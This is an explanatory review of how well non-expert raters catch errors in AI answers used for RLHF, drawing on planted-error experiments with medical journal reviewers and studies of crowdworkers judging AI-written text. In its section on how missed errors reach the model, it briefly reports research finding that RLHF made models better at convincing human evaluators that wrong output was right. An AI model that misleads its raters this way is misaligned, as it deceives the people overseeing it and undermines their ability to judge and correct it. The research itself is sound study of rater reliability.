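# Can non-expert raters detect the errors they are asked to penalize?

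## What raters are asked to do and what a planted-error test measures

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called *raters*, to judge the systems' answers. A *non-expert rater* lacks specialist knowledge of the answer's subject. For example, a lawyer who judges an answer about heart medicine is a non-expert for that answer. Developers use the judgments to measure how good a system is and to train it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both uses depend on raters noticing when an answer contains something false. A planted-error test measures how often readers notice such errors. Someone puts known mistakes into a text, gives the text to readers and counts how many of the mistakes they report.

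Developers tell raters to mark falsehoods down. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes the instructions given to raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They describe a truthful output as one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". In most cases, raters were to "rate an output that's more truthful and harmless higher" than one that was merely more helpful. The exception was an answer that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful and not about anything high-stakes. More importantly, these rules governed the final evaluation of the model. When the same project collected its training data, it had raters put helpfulness above truthfulness.

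More recently, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, published a rulebook for raters along with more than 40,000 comparisons collected for the chipmaker NVIDIA. It defines a correct response as one with "no hallucinations, no mistakes" (a hallucination is something the AI made up) and has separate boxes to tick for incorrect and missing information. Raters could check claims with a search engine but not with AI tools. A search engine helps, but raters have to doubt a claim before they look it up.

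### How a missed error reaches the model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to can green beans at home, and it gives this answer (invented for the purpose):

> Trim the beans, pack them into clean jars, cover them with hot water and leave an inch of space at the top. Close the jars and heat them. Stored somewhere cool, the beans will keep safely for a year. Canning goes back to Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner who published the method in 1850.

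The answer gives the wrong year for Appert's publication, which was 1810. It also leaves out that the jars must go into a pressure canner, because boiling water alone does not kill the spores that cause botulism.

A rater sees this answer next to a second one, which mentions the pressure canner and has the right date but is long and clumsy. The rater has never canned anything, notices neither error, and picks the first answer because it is clearer. That choice becomes a *preference label*, which records which of two answers a rater judged better but not what the rater overlooked.

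Next, the developer trains a *reward model*, a second model that learns from many such labels to give any answer a score. The common way of doing this, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices with one formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and a 2-point lead for A means about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices raters made, so a label in favor of the flawed bean answer raises its score and lowers the correct answer's. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If raters have tended to prefer brisk instructions without warnings, the chatbot will drift towards writing them, including on subjects other than beans.

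A single overlooked error can affect several training comparisons. Raters for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking became training data. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them.

Reward models tolerate a fair amount of error in their training labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted labels and found that between a sixth and a third of them had to be wrong before the reward signal halved. Pairwise accuracy, the standard check on a reward model, hardly changed, so this kind of damage could easily go unnoticed. With half the labels corrupted, using the reward model to pick the best of several answers worked no better than picking at random, while the scores it gave kept rising. Wu's models were small (up to 2 billion parameters), so the exact thresholds may not apply to the largest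 systems.

Missed errors may do more damage than random slips. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the standard approach treats disagreement between raters as noise around one stable preference, which averages out with enough labels. But missed errors need not average out. If most people don't know about botulism, a thousand more labels from similar people will only train the reward model more strongly to score the short answer higher.

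*Truthful AI* (2021) argued that a system may learn to be truthful if human feedback reliably penalizes falsehoods, but warned that people may approve a false statement because it is complex and hard to evaluate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that, on question-answering and programming tasks, RLHF consequently made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong output was right.

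### Who does the rating

More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions worked on the NVIDIA data through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. General questions, which make up 46% of the data, had no such requirement.

Google's raters work for contractors. One contractor, GlobalLogic, started generalist raters at $16 an hour and "super raters" at $21, according to a Guardian report that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. The super raters had to have a master's degree or a doctorate and were typically writers, teachers and people from creative fields, according to a WIRED piece that Slashdot quotes. They are highly educated but not experts on most of what people ask chatbots. Anthropic states in its system card for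 Claude Opus 4.8, which ConductAtlas excerpts, that workers from data work platforms help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Raters' accuracy depends partly on their working conditions. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and more than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The sample is small and the publisher is a union that campaigns for these workers, but the complaint about time is relevant here because looking up a date takes time.

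More of the money now goes to professionals. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Many of these better-paid workers are laid-off professionals, underemployed writers or recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Some now write detailed criteria for what a good answer in their field must contain, instead of comparing answers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), attributes this change to a worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had become very good at sounding clever but were still unreliable.

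AI models produce labels too. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) prompts a model to act as "an expert summary rater" and output 1 or 2 for the better of two summaries, with accuracy among the criteria. Automated raters can still depend on human ones. WIRED's report suggested that GlobalLogic was using its human raters to train a system to rate Google's answers automatically, and such a system can learn to miss the same errors they miss.

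### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and prevalence

In the bean answer, leaving out the pressure canner is a *major error*, meaning one that undermines the text's conclusion, here that the beans will keep safely for a year. The wrong date for Appert's publication is a *minor error* because it doesn't affect anyone's safety. The NVIDIA rulebook makes much the same distinction with a football example. An answer that names the right winner of Euro 2024 but gets both the date and the city wrong should rank above one that gets the date and city right but the winner wrong.

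The missing canner is also an *omission error*, made by removing information the text needs, whereas the date error adds something false. Omissions are difficult for raters because every remaining sentence can be true.

Suppose a tester plants these two errors in a correct answer and shows it to 20 raters. Five report the missing canner and ten report the date. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of the errors present that raters report, so it is 25% for the major error and 50% for the minor one. The pooled rate is 15 out of 40 possible reports, or about 38%, which doesn't show that these raters did worse on the error that could put someone in hospital.

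A high detection rate proves little by itself, because a rater who marked every answer wrong would score 100%. So the tester also needs a *clean copy*, a version of the text with no planted error. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is how often raters mark correct items as wrong. If 3 of 20 raters mark the clean copy as wrong, f is 15%.

*Prevalence* is the share of items that contain an error. In a test, the tester chooses the prevalence and might put errors in half the answers. In the answers that raters see at work, it could be 5% or 40%, and someone has to estimate it separately. Prevalence is one of the three numbers that determine *label reliability*, the probability that a label about accuracy matches the truth.

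The "human false positive rate" in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is the share of wrong outputs that people judge correct. It equals 1 − d, although the name suggests f, so a false positive rate of 60% means a detection rate of 40%.

### Why agreement between raters cannot settle the matter

An easier way to check raters is to see whether they agree. The InstructGPT project chose its raters partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers' own. Its other criteria concerned sensitive content, and none tested whether a candidate could spot a false statement. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair and reported a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

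That figure is high partly because of how the researchers processed the data. For each pair, they kept only the three judgments that agreed best, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. In the bean example, if three raters who knew nothing about botulism preferred the short answer and a fourth who did know about it marked the other as much better, the researchers would drop the fourth judgment as the outlier and keep three that agree on the wrong answer.

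Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, give real evidence of the same gap. They had crowdworkers mark whether AI-written texts contained various kinds of error. Agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a similar scale, which they call good, and more than 97% of the attention checks came out right. In a follow-up experiment they went through 300 examples themselves, and found that the crowdworkers had under-reported factual errors, especially in answers written in an assertive tone. These raters were awake and broadly of one mind, and as a group they were still too lenient. (The comparison is imperfect, since the researchers' own reading is not strictly unbiased, as they acknowledge.)

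Agreement among raters doesn't show that they know the truth, because they may all be responding to the same misleading cue. Hosking and colleagues found that irrelevance can be such a cue. Raters who were shown an answer to a different question marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, although being off-topic does not make a statement false. Asking raters whether they stand by their choice doesn't help much either. When Wu secretly swapped people's recorded preferences, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

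Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people should ask whether labels measure the right thing before working out how to combine them. They are concerned with value judgments, where it is hard to say what the right answer would be. Facts can be checked, and a planted error makes the check simple. The tester changes one statement in a verified text, and so knows what is wrong before any rater sees it. A specialist could instead search ordinary answers for the errors that AI systems make on their own, but specialists miss errors too, so nobody would know the total number of errors, which is necessary for calculating a detection rate.

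### Why the longest record comes from journals

Medical journals have run planted-error tests on their peer reviewers since the 1990s, long before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings. In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to specialists, who report its faults. To learn how well this works, an editor can plant errors in a manuscript, send it to a few hundred reviewers, and count the errors they report. Reviewers have typically reported about a third of the planted errors or fewer.

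Journal reviewers are specialists in the subject, or close to it, and most people who rate AI output are not. Because of this difference, the journal figures probably overstate how well those raters would detect errors.

The effect of the other difference is harder to predict. Most errors planted in manuscripts are errors of method, such as a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments or a conclusion that the data don't support, and a careful reader can often find them by thinking about what is on the page. The error in the bean answer is one of fact, and nothing in the answer suggests that 1850 is wrong, so a rater must either know the date or look it up. But looking it up takes a minute, and four sentences about beans are much easier to check than a whole manuscript. A rater might do better than a journal reviewer on some facts and far worse on others, depending on what the rater knows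 and which sentences seem worth a search.

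## How many planted errors journal reviewers catch

Most of the evidence on journal reviewers comes from four experiments published between 1994 and 2008. In each, researchers sent the same faulty medical manuscripts to well over a hundred reviewers. In the three experiments that counted planted errors, the average reviewer reported between a quarter and a third of the serious ones.

### Invented studies

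A journal normally sends a paper to two or three reviewers, so if one of them returns a report with few criticisms, the editor can't easily tell whether the reviewer was careless or the paper was good. Nylenna, Riis and Karlsson (1994), in *Multiple Blinded Reviews of the Same Two Manuscripts*, invented two flawed studies and sent the manuscripts to 180 reviewers in Scandinavia, which let them compare many reports on the same text. They mainly wanted to know how a reviewer's background and the language of the manuscript affected the assessment, so their experiment doesn't provide a detection rate to compare with later ones.

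For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a manuscript about a made-up trial of a migraine drug, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to 262 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. They received 203 reviews. The 15 reviewers who recommended acceptance found 17.3% of the major errors, the 67 who recommended revision found 29.6%, and the 117 who recommended rejection found 39.1%. The average across all these reviewers is about 34%.

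The 15 reviewers who would have published the paper had found, on average, fewer than two of its ten major errors. Those who rejected it had found more, as expected, since errors are a reason to reject. The favorable verdicts therefore came from the people who had noticed least, which matters to anyone who uses verdicts as labels. Similarly, the rater who preferred the bean answer without the pressure canner did so because they hadn't noticed the omission.

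Baxt and colleagues also found that 68% of the reviewers, who knew the field, did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions. Spotting this takes no outside knowledge, because the results and the conclusions are both in the manuscript.

### Eight weaknesses in a real paper

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had already accepted for publication. They sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database and received 221 reports (53%). On average, the reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none, according to HowStuffWorks.

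The experiment mainly tested anonymity, varying whether reviewers saw the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports. Neither changed how many weaknesses they found, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. Hiding the authors' names did seem to roughly halve the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, although the margin of error extends to no effect. Because verdicts can change without reviewers finding more or fewer errors, a change in verdicts is poor evidence of a change in detection.

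Reviewers who know they are being tested might take more care because someone is watching, or less because the paper isn't a real submission. To check this, Godlee and colleagues sent the paper to one group in the journal's usual way, without mentioning a study. These reviewers did not do detectably better or worse than a group who got the same instructions but knew about the study. Reviewers in the two groups found 1.9 weaknesses on average. With only about 44 reports per group, the study could have missed a small difference. Still, it would be hard to blame the low detection rate on reviewers not taking the exercise seriously, because some of them thought they were doing a normal review.

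Reviewers may have noticed some of the weaknesses they didn't report. Greenhalgh, one of the reviewers, stopped after listing three fatal flaws.

### Three papers and 600 reviewers

The largest of the four experiments also took place at the BMJ. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether a short course would make reviewers better. The researchers took three published papers, each describing a randomized controlled trial (an experiment that assigns people to treatments by chance). They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. They chose trials about medical records and communication, which come up in every branch of medicine, so that no reviewer would find the subject too unfamiliar.

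Of 1,256 reviewers, 609 (48%) agreed to take part. They knew that the papers belonged to a study, were not paid and had three weeks for each review. Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after the second. Two researchers independently counted the major errors reported in each review. Their counts agreed closely (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the results don't depend much on who did the counting.

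Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 (29%) of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. Reviewers caught a smaller share of the minor errors, reporting an average of between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five (about 17% to 22%), according to Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*.

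The rise from the first paper to the third isn't good evidence that reviewers improved. By the second paper, two of the three groups had received some training, which helped slightly. The untrained group found only 2.13 major errors (24%) in the second paper and 2.71 (30%) in the third, so the papers evidently weren't equally difficult. Weaker reviewers had also dropped out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. The 29% from the first paper is the best single figure because it comes before the training and the dropouts.

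An average of 2.58 could mean that every reviewer is mediocre or that a few good ones are making up for many poor ones. The spread gives some idea of which. Houghton gives the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual reviewers typically fall from the average, as 1.9 errors. Suppose instead that all reviewers were equally able and had the same 28.7% chance of reporting each error, independently of the others. Luck alone would then produce a standard deviation of

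√(9 × 0.287 × 0.713) ≈ 1.36

The real spread is much wider, so reviewers must differ in skill, effort or how much they write down. Smith, who edited the BMJ when these experiments took place, recalled in *Peer review* (2006) that nobody ever spotted all of the errors, some reviewers spotted none, and most found about a quarter. A test of 20 raters is likely to show similar variation, and the group's average detection rate may describe few of them.

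#### Which errors they saw

In all three papers, reviewers reported biased randomization more often than any other error. A proper trial assigns treatments by chance. If the staff can influence or predict the assignment (say, because it depends on the day of the week), the healthier patients may end up in one group, making the treatment look better or worse than it is. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

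Together these figures suggest that about half of all reviewers found the biased randomization, the most visible error, although reviewers for this journal see trials all the time. If so, the other eight major errors in the first paper had an average detection rate of only about 26%.

Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to count on reviewers to notice errors in a study's context, such as a poor justification for the study. Reviewers likely notice randomization errors more often because they know to check randomization in a trial, and the methods section should contain what they need to check it. To see that a paper misdescribes its background, a reviewer has to know the earlier research or look it up. The abstract of the 2008 paper reports no test of this explanation, but if it is right, raters are likely to miss false dates and figures for the same reason.

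### Comparing the detection rates

The table compares the three counting experiments. The percentages for Schroter and colleagues cover only major errors, and Godlee and colleagues did not divide their eight weaknesses into major and minor.

| Experiment | Planted errors | Reviewers who took part | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | 203 of 262 (77%) | 34% of major errors (17% among those who accepted, 39% among those who rejected) |
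| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 221 of 420 (53%) | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major, 5 minor | 609 of 1,256 agreed (48%) | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major, 5 minor | those still taking part | 30% (24% without training) |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major, 5 minor | those still taking part | 33% (30% without training) |

The rates are close even though the experiments used different papers, errors and journals. The 30% figure still depends on how obvious the researchers made the errors, since they could have planted some that everyone would catch or that nobody would. All of them chose errors that a competent reviewer ought to notice, yet competent reviewers missed more than half.

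The detection rate among all reviewers on the journals' lists may be even lower. Between a quarter and a half of the reviewers in these experiments declined to take part or never sent a report, so their detection rates are unknown. In the Schroter trial, reviewers who dropped out had found about a fifth fewer major errors than those who stayed. If the reviewers who never joined were like those who dropped out, the published averages slightly overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

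A bigger gap in the evidence is that none of the three experiments included a manuscript without planted errors, so we can't tell how often reviewers objected to something that was fine. This may not matter much for a journal, because an editor reads the complaints and can dismiss unfounded ones. That check isn't possible when a reward model is trained on preference labels alone, because the labels don't include the rater's reasons.

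How easily reviewers notice an error can also depend on the text around it. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors, summarizes an experiment in which Emerson, Warme and colleagues gave 210 reviewers for two orthopedics journals one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in the main finding, which was that the treatment worked in one and made no difference in the other. Reviewers detected more errors in the version in which the treatment made no difference. They also gave the identical methods a higher score when the treatment worked.

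Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo saw a similar effect when crowdworkers under-reported factual errors in assertive answers. A welcome result in one case and a confident tone in the other made readers more lenient. A detection rate measured on dry, hesitant answers might therefore be too high for the polished answers raters usually see.

### Errors nobody planted

Planted errors are artificial, and readers might be better at detecting the mistakes authors really make. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) tested readers on a published paper with many real errors, which reported a study of stem cell treatment in 391 patients with heart failure. They looked only at *discrepancies*, meaning two or more statements that cannot all be true, and left out matters of opinion, such as whether the study was well designed.

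A reader can find some of the discrepancies with arithmetic alone. In a group of 200 patients, each patient is 0.5% of the total, so 18.0% and 18.5% are possible shares but the paper's 18.1% is not. A measure of oxygen use fell by 7, from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table listed the fall as 29.3. Some patients were recorded as attending follow-up visits after they had died or dropped out of contact.

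Cole and colleagues approached 343 people at conferences and places of academic work, and 260 of them in seven countries agreed to read the paper. Half were medical students, and the rest ranged from junior doctors to professors. Cole and colleagues told them to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. The paper contained 39, so the 260 readers had 10,140 chances in total to find one. They did so 474 times, or 4.7% of the time.

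Of the 260 readers, 62% found no discrepancies and one found 26. Readers most often noticed a significant difference between the two groups' heart function at the start of the study, but 82% missed it. None noticed that the paper implied one patient had a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

A rate of 4.7% is far below the 25% to 34% for planted errors, but the two aren't directly comparable. Journal reviewers are more experienced than medical students and had weeks to spend on a review, whereas the typical reader in this study spent about 20 minutes. There were also many more errors to find, and finding all 39 would have taken a lot of patience. But experience and time explain only part of the gap. Readers who had published research and spent at least the typical amount of time still found just 11.5%. How readers used the time also mattered. Although the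 instructions were explicit, only 30% of readers later described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables. Many had been reading for the conclusions or comparing the two groups of patients, as people normally do with a trial.

Of these studies, this one is probably the closest to a rater's situation. Many of the readers weren't specialists, they read for minutes rather than weeks, and many didn't quite follow the instruction to look for mistakes. Raters get the same kind of instruction when a rulebook requires them to penalize false statements.

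Even the 4.7% is uncertain, because nobody planted these errors and their total number is unknown. Cole and colleagues had studied the paper at length and knew of 37 discrepancies before they started, and their readers found two more. If everyone missed others, the real detection rate is lower.

#### How many errors get into print

Other papers contain contradictions like these too. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (2015) compared 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones. The retracted reports contained 348 discrepancies and the unretracted reports 131. The median for the unretracted reports was zero, so at least half had no discrepancies and the rest contained all 131. Errors in real texts tend to cluster like this, and a test with exactly one error in every faulty item won't reproduce that pattern.

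In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used AI to look for mistakes in AI research. They built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. One copy of the model searched for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and a second copy removed false alarms from the list. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most were small, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on where they appeared, had at least one mistake that the checker marked as potentially substantive, meaning that it could change a result or mislead a typical reader.

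The count depends on the checker's accuracy, which Bianchi and colleagues tested in two ways. They reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed that 263 (83.2%) were real. To see how many mistakes the checker missed, they made three copies of each of five papers written by members of the team and planted six errors in every copy. The checker found 60% of these 90 errors.

These two figures make it possible to correct the raw count. Multiplying by the share that were real removes the false alarms, and dividing by the share that the checker found adds back the ones it missed:

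4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

This estimate is rough because the hand-checked papers were unusual in all having at least one potentially substantive flag, and because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. It does show that the checker misses more mistakes than it wrongly flags, so the true number of mistakes is probably higher than the number flagged.

None of this gives a detection rate for the people who reviewed those papers. The counts include only published mistakes, and nobody recorded how many others the reviewers caught and the authors fixed before publication. Some of the published mistakes may also have been introduced in the final revision, after the reviewers had finished. The counts do show that specialists outside medicine also regularly miss errors, in this case ones that no experimenter planted.

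One of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed resembles the wrong date in the bean answer. A 2018 ICLR paper reported that a dataset had 30 million pairs of items and that the first 15 million were used for training. The dataset actually has about 0.3 million pairs. The two reported numbers are consistent with each other and nothing in the sentence looks odd, so a reviewer could have caught the mistake only by knowing the dataset or looking it up. The checker had no search tool, so the right figure must have come from its training.

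## How many errors non-expert raters catch in AI-written answers

Few researchers have given non-expert raters AI-written answers with known errors and counted how many the raters reported, as the journal experiments did with reviewers. In the closest experiments, non-expert raters caught between about 5% and 54% of the errors. The lowest figure is for a factual error, and the highest is for a reasoning mistake visible on the page. Other studies asked raters only which answer was better or how accurate an answer seemed, so their results can't be turned into a detection rate.

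### Choosing between a correct answer and a flawed one

In *Style Over Substance*, which used AI models that are now outdated, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions each. Some versions were factually correct, including some that were only half as long or had spelling or grammar mistakes. Others contained one minor factual error, about three minor ones or about three major ones. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, and major ones were false facts and bad advice. For example, an answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The researchers checked all the answers by hand because GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors they had asked for.

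Next, 377 crowdworkers compared the answers two at a time, picking the better one or declaring a tie. Another 20 people, all with at least a master's degree, judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs. Wu and Aji call these 20 people experts, but they had no special knowledge of the questions' subjects, so they were non-expert raters too.

The results are Elo ratings. This system comes from chess and turns wins and losses into a score for each version, starting from 1,000. The gap between two ratings translates into a win rate, with a tie counting as half a win:

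P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The table gives some of the ratings and, in brackets, how often the full-length correct answer should beat each version.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Degree-holders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 (52%) | 1137 (54%) |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 (58%) | 1024 (69%) |
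| Several major factual errors | 1025 (59%) | 892 (83%) |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 (67%) | 1029 (68%) |
| Correct, but with bad grammar | 1015 (61%) | 1108 (58%) |

The crowdworkers preferred the correct answer to one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They penalized an answer more for being short than for giving bad advice. The degree-holders did much better on major errors, but they either rarely noticed a single minor error or didn't much mind it.

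These ratings are relative, so they don't give a detection rate. A rater might see an error and still prefer the answer because it is more detailed. If everyone who noticed an error chose the correct answer and everyone else picked at random, a win rate of 59% among crowdworkers would mean that 19% of them noticed an error, and 83% among degree-holders would mean that 65% did. Both estimates depend on this guess about how people choose.

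Indifference to errors probably doesn't explain the crowd's result. Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, and the crowd still gave short answers with several major errors almost the same accuracy rating as short correct ones (955 and 963). The degree-holders' accuracy ratings for the two differed by 253 points.

The crowd's choices barely agreed with those of the degree-holders (Cohen's kappa of 0.08) or two AI judges (0.10 and 0.11). But the degree-holders agreed with the AI judges hardly any better (0.09 and 0.14), so we can't tell from the low agreement which group was right. The degree-holders' ratings are also less certain because they are based on about 33 comparisons per version.

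### Marking the errors themselves

The 2023 experiment by Hosking and colleagues, which found crowdworkers too lenient on assertive answers, comes closer to measuring a detection rate because the crowdworkers marked factual errors directly. AI models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, and the researchers varied the tone through the models' instructions. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic. Raters saw only the answers, and their guidelines asked them to check facts with Google or Wikipedia.

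Raters marked 4.3% of the ordinary answers as factually wrong, while the researchers found errors in 20.3%. The figures were 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive answers, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious ones. Raters were least likely to mark assertive answers as wrong, although the researchers found errors in those most often.

Each pair of figures gives an upper limit on the share of faulty answers that raters caught, which they reached only if every mark was justified. The limit is 4.3 / 20.3 = 21% for ordinary answers, 9% for assertive answers and 57% for cautious ones. These limits are rough because the researchers marked only 300 answers themselves, or about 60 for each of the five styles they tested. They also combined several raters' marks by taking the most common one, so the majority could outvote a rater who had spotted an error, and a single rater's detection rate may have been higher.

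A rater can notice an error and still not lower the score for it. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. In the experiment on tone, assertive answers tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match). Nobody had asked these raters to look for errors, so they may have missed the errors rather than forgiven them. Raters who first went through a list of possible errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely.

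In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators accepted well-formed but wrong answers as credible. They also confused correctness with relevance, as Hosking's crowdworkers had.

#### A second look at labels that said "consistent"

Researchers can miss errors too, so the comparison with their own marking is only as reliable as that marking. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, re-checked human labels with a stricter procedure. They took summaries from an existing dataset, DeFacto, in which annotators had recorded whether each summary was consistent with its source text. An AI model proposed errors, and the researchers confirmed or rejected each one.

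Of 500 summaries that the annotators had labeled consistent, 128 (26%) contained at least one inconsistency. The researchers dropped another 88 because they couldn't decide whether those were consistent, so only 284 of the 500 labels were clearly correct. Finding these errors required no outside knowledge. In the paper's opening example, the source gives Neil Armstrong's age as 38 and Buzz Aldrin's as 39, but the summary gives both as 39.

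This result means that 26% of the summaries the annotators passed were faulty, not that they missed 26% of the errors. That share depends on how many summaries were faulty to begin with. The full sample, which also included more than a thousand summaries the annotators had already labeled inconsistent, gives a loose upper limit on the share of errors they caught. The re-check raised the number of known errors in the full sample from 1,627 to 2,131, so the earlier list contained at most 76% of the errors. Even that figure overstates what the annotators caught, because Peisakhovsky and colleagues had already filled some gaps in the list before the re-check. However, the dataset was meant to help people revise summaries, which doesn't require a complete list of errors.

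### Experiments that count what raters catch

Two experiments from 2026 used planted errors and recorded who found them. Detection was lower in a small pilot reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The 21 participants each read three AI-written recommendations for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. One recommendation was correct, one broke a requirement stated in the task, and one contained a factual error that contradicted one of its supporting sources. Six participants (29%) identified the broken requirement, and one (5%) identified the factual error.

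Because the sample had only 21 people, the true detection rate for the factual error could be as high as 24%. But Zheng and colleagues worried that detection was too low to show differences between groups, so they left factual errors out of the main experiment.

That experiment had 180 participants, who each read one sound answer and two that broke a requirement. In one case, a lock had to be in place within a week, and the answer recommended an option that would take two weeks. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so participants only had to compare the two to find the error. Participants named the error in 38% of the faulty answers. The figure was 30% for a second group, whose assistant had first asked them two questions about their preferences, but the difference could be due to chance. Most participants (143 of 180) said that in daily life they usually verify an AI's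 details and weigh the alternatives themselves.

The researchers told participants to judge each answer against the requirements but never mentioned errors. People who expect errors might find more of them.

Some participants noticed errors without reporting them. When the researchers explained the errors at the end, the two groups said they had noticed 50% and 40% of them. Hindsight probably inflates those figures, but people had named only 72% of the errors they said they had noticed. In Wu's 2026 experiment with swapped preferences, nine participants could describe the swaps afterwards but had not objected to any at the time. An error that a rater notices but doesn't report has the same effect on training as one the rater missed.

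Participants also asked for changes to faulty answers for reasons unrelated to the error. In the group without questions, they asked for changes to 61% of the faulty answers but named the error in only 38% of all faulty answers. They also asked for changes to 39% of the sound answers, though this isn't a false-alarm rate because some requests were a matter of taste. Judging by these verdicts alone, which are the only feedback a reward model gets, would overestimate how many errors the participants had found.

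#### An experiment with both rates

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, measured both error detection and false alarms. They paid 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and logistics $70 an hour to judge whether each of 15 answers was correct. GPT-5 had written the answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. In seven of them, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion without changing the reasoning above it.

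| Length of answer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

For short answers, participants marked 25% of the incorrect answers as wrong, but they also marked nearly the same share of the correct answers as wrong. They would have done about as well by marking a quarter of the answers wrong at random. Without the false-alarm rate, the 25% would have suggested that they had some ability to detect errors.

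Length may not explain the differences. The seven faulty answers were divided among three lengths, so each detection rate is based on only two or three questions, some of which may have been harder than others. The margins of error are also wide, running from 13% to 42% for short answers. The errors were in reasoning, so the experiment did not measure how well the same people would spot a factual error such as a wrong date.

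### When raters search the web

Raters seem to do considerably better when they check one sentence at a time and can search the web. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 online workers to check 1,918 sentences from real answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Each worker saw the full answer, researched one sentence from it online and judged whether that sentence was accurate. The researchers used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct label.

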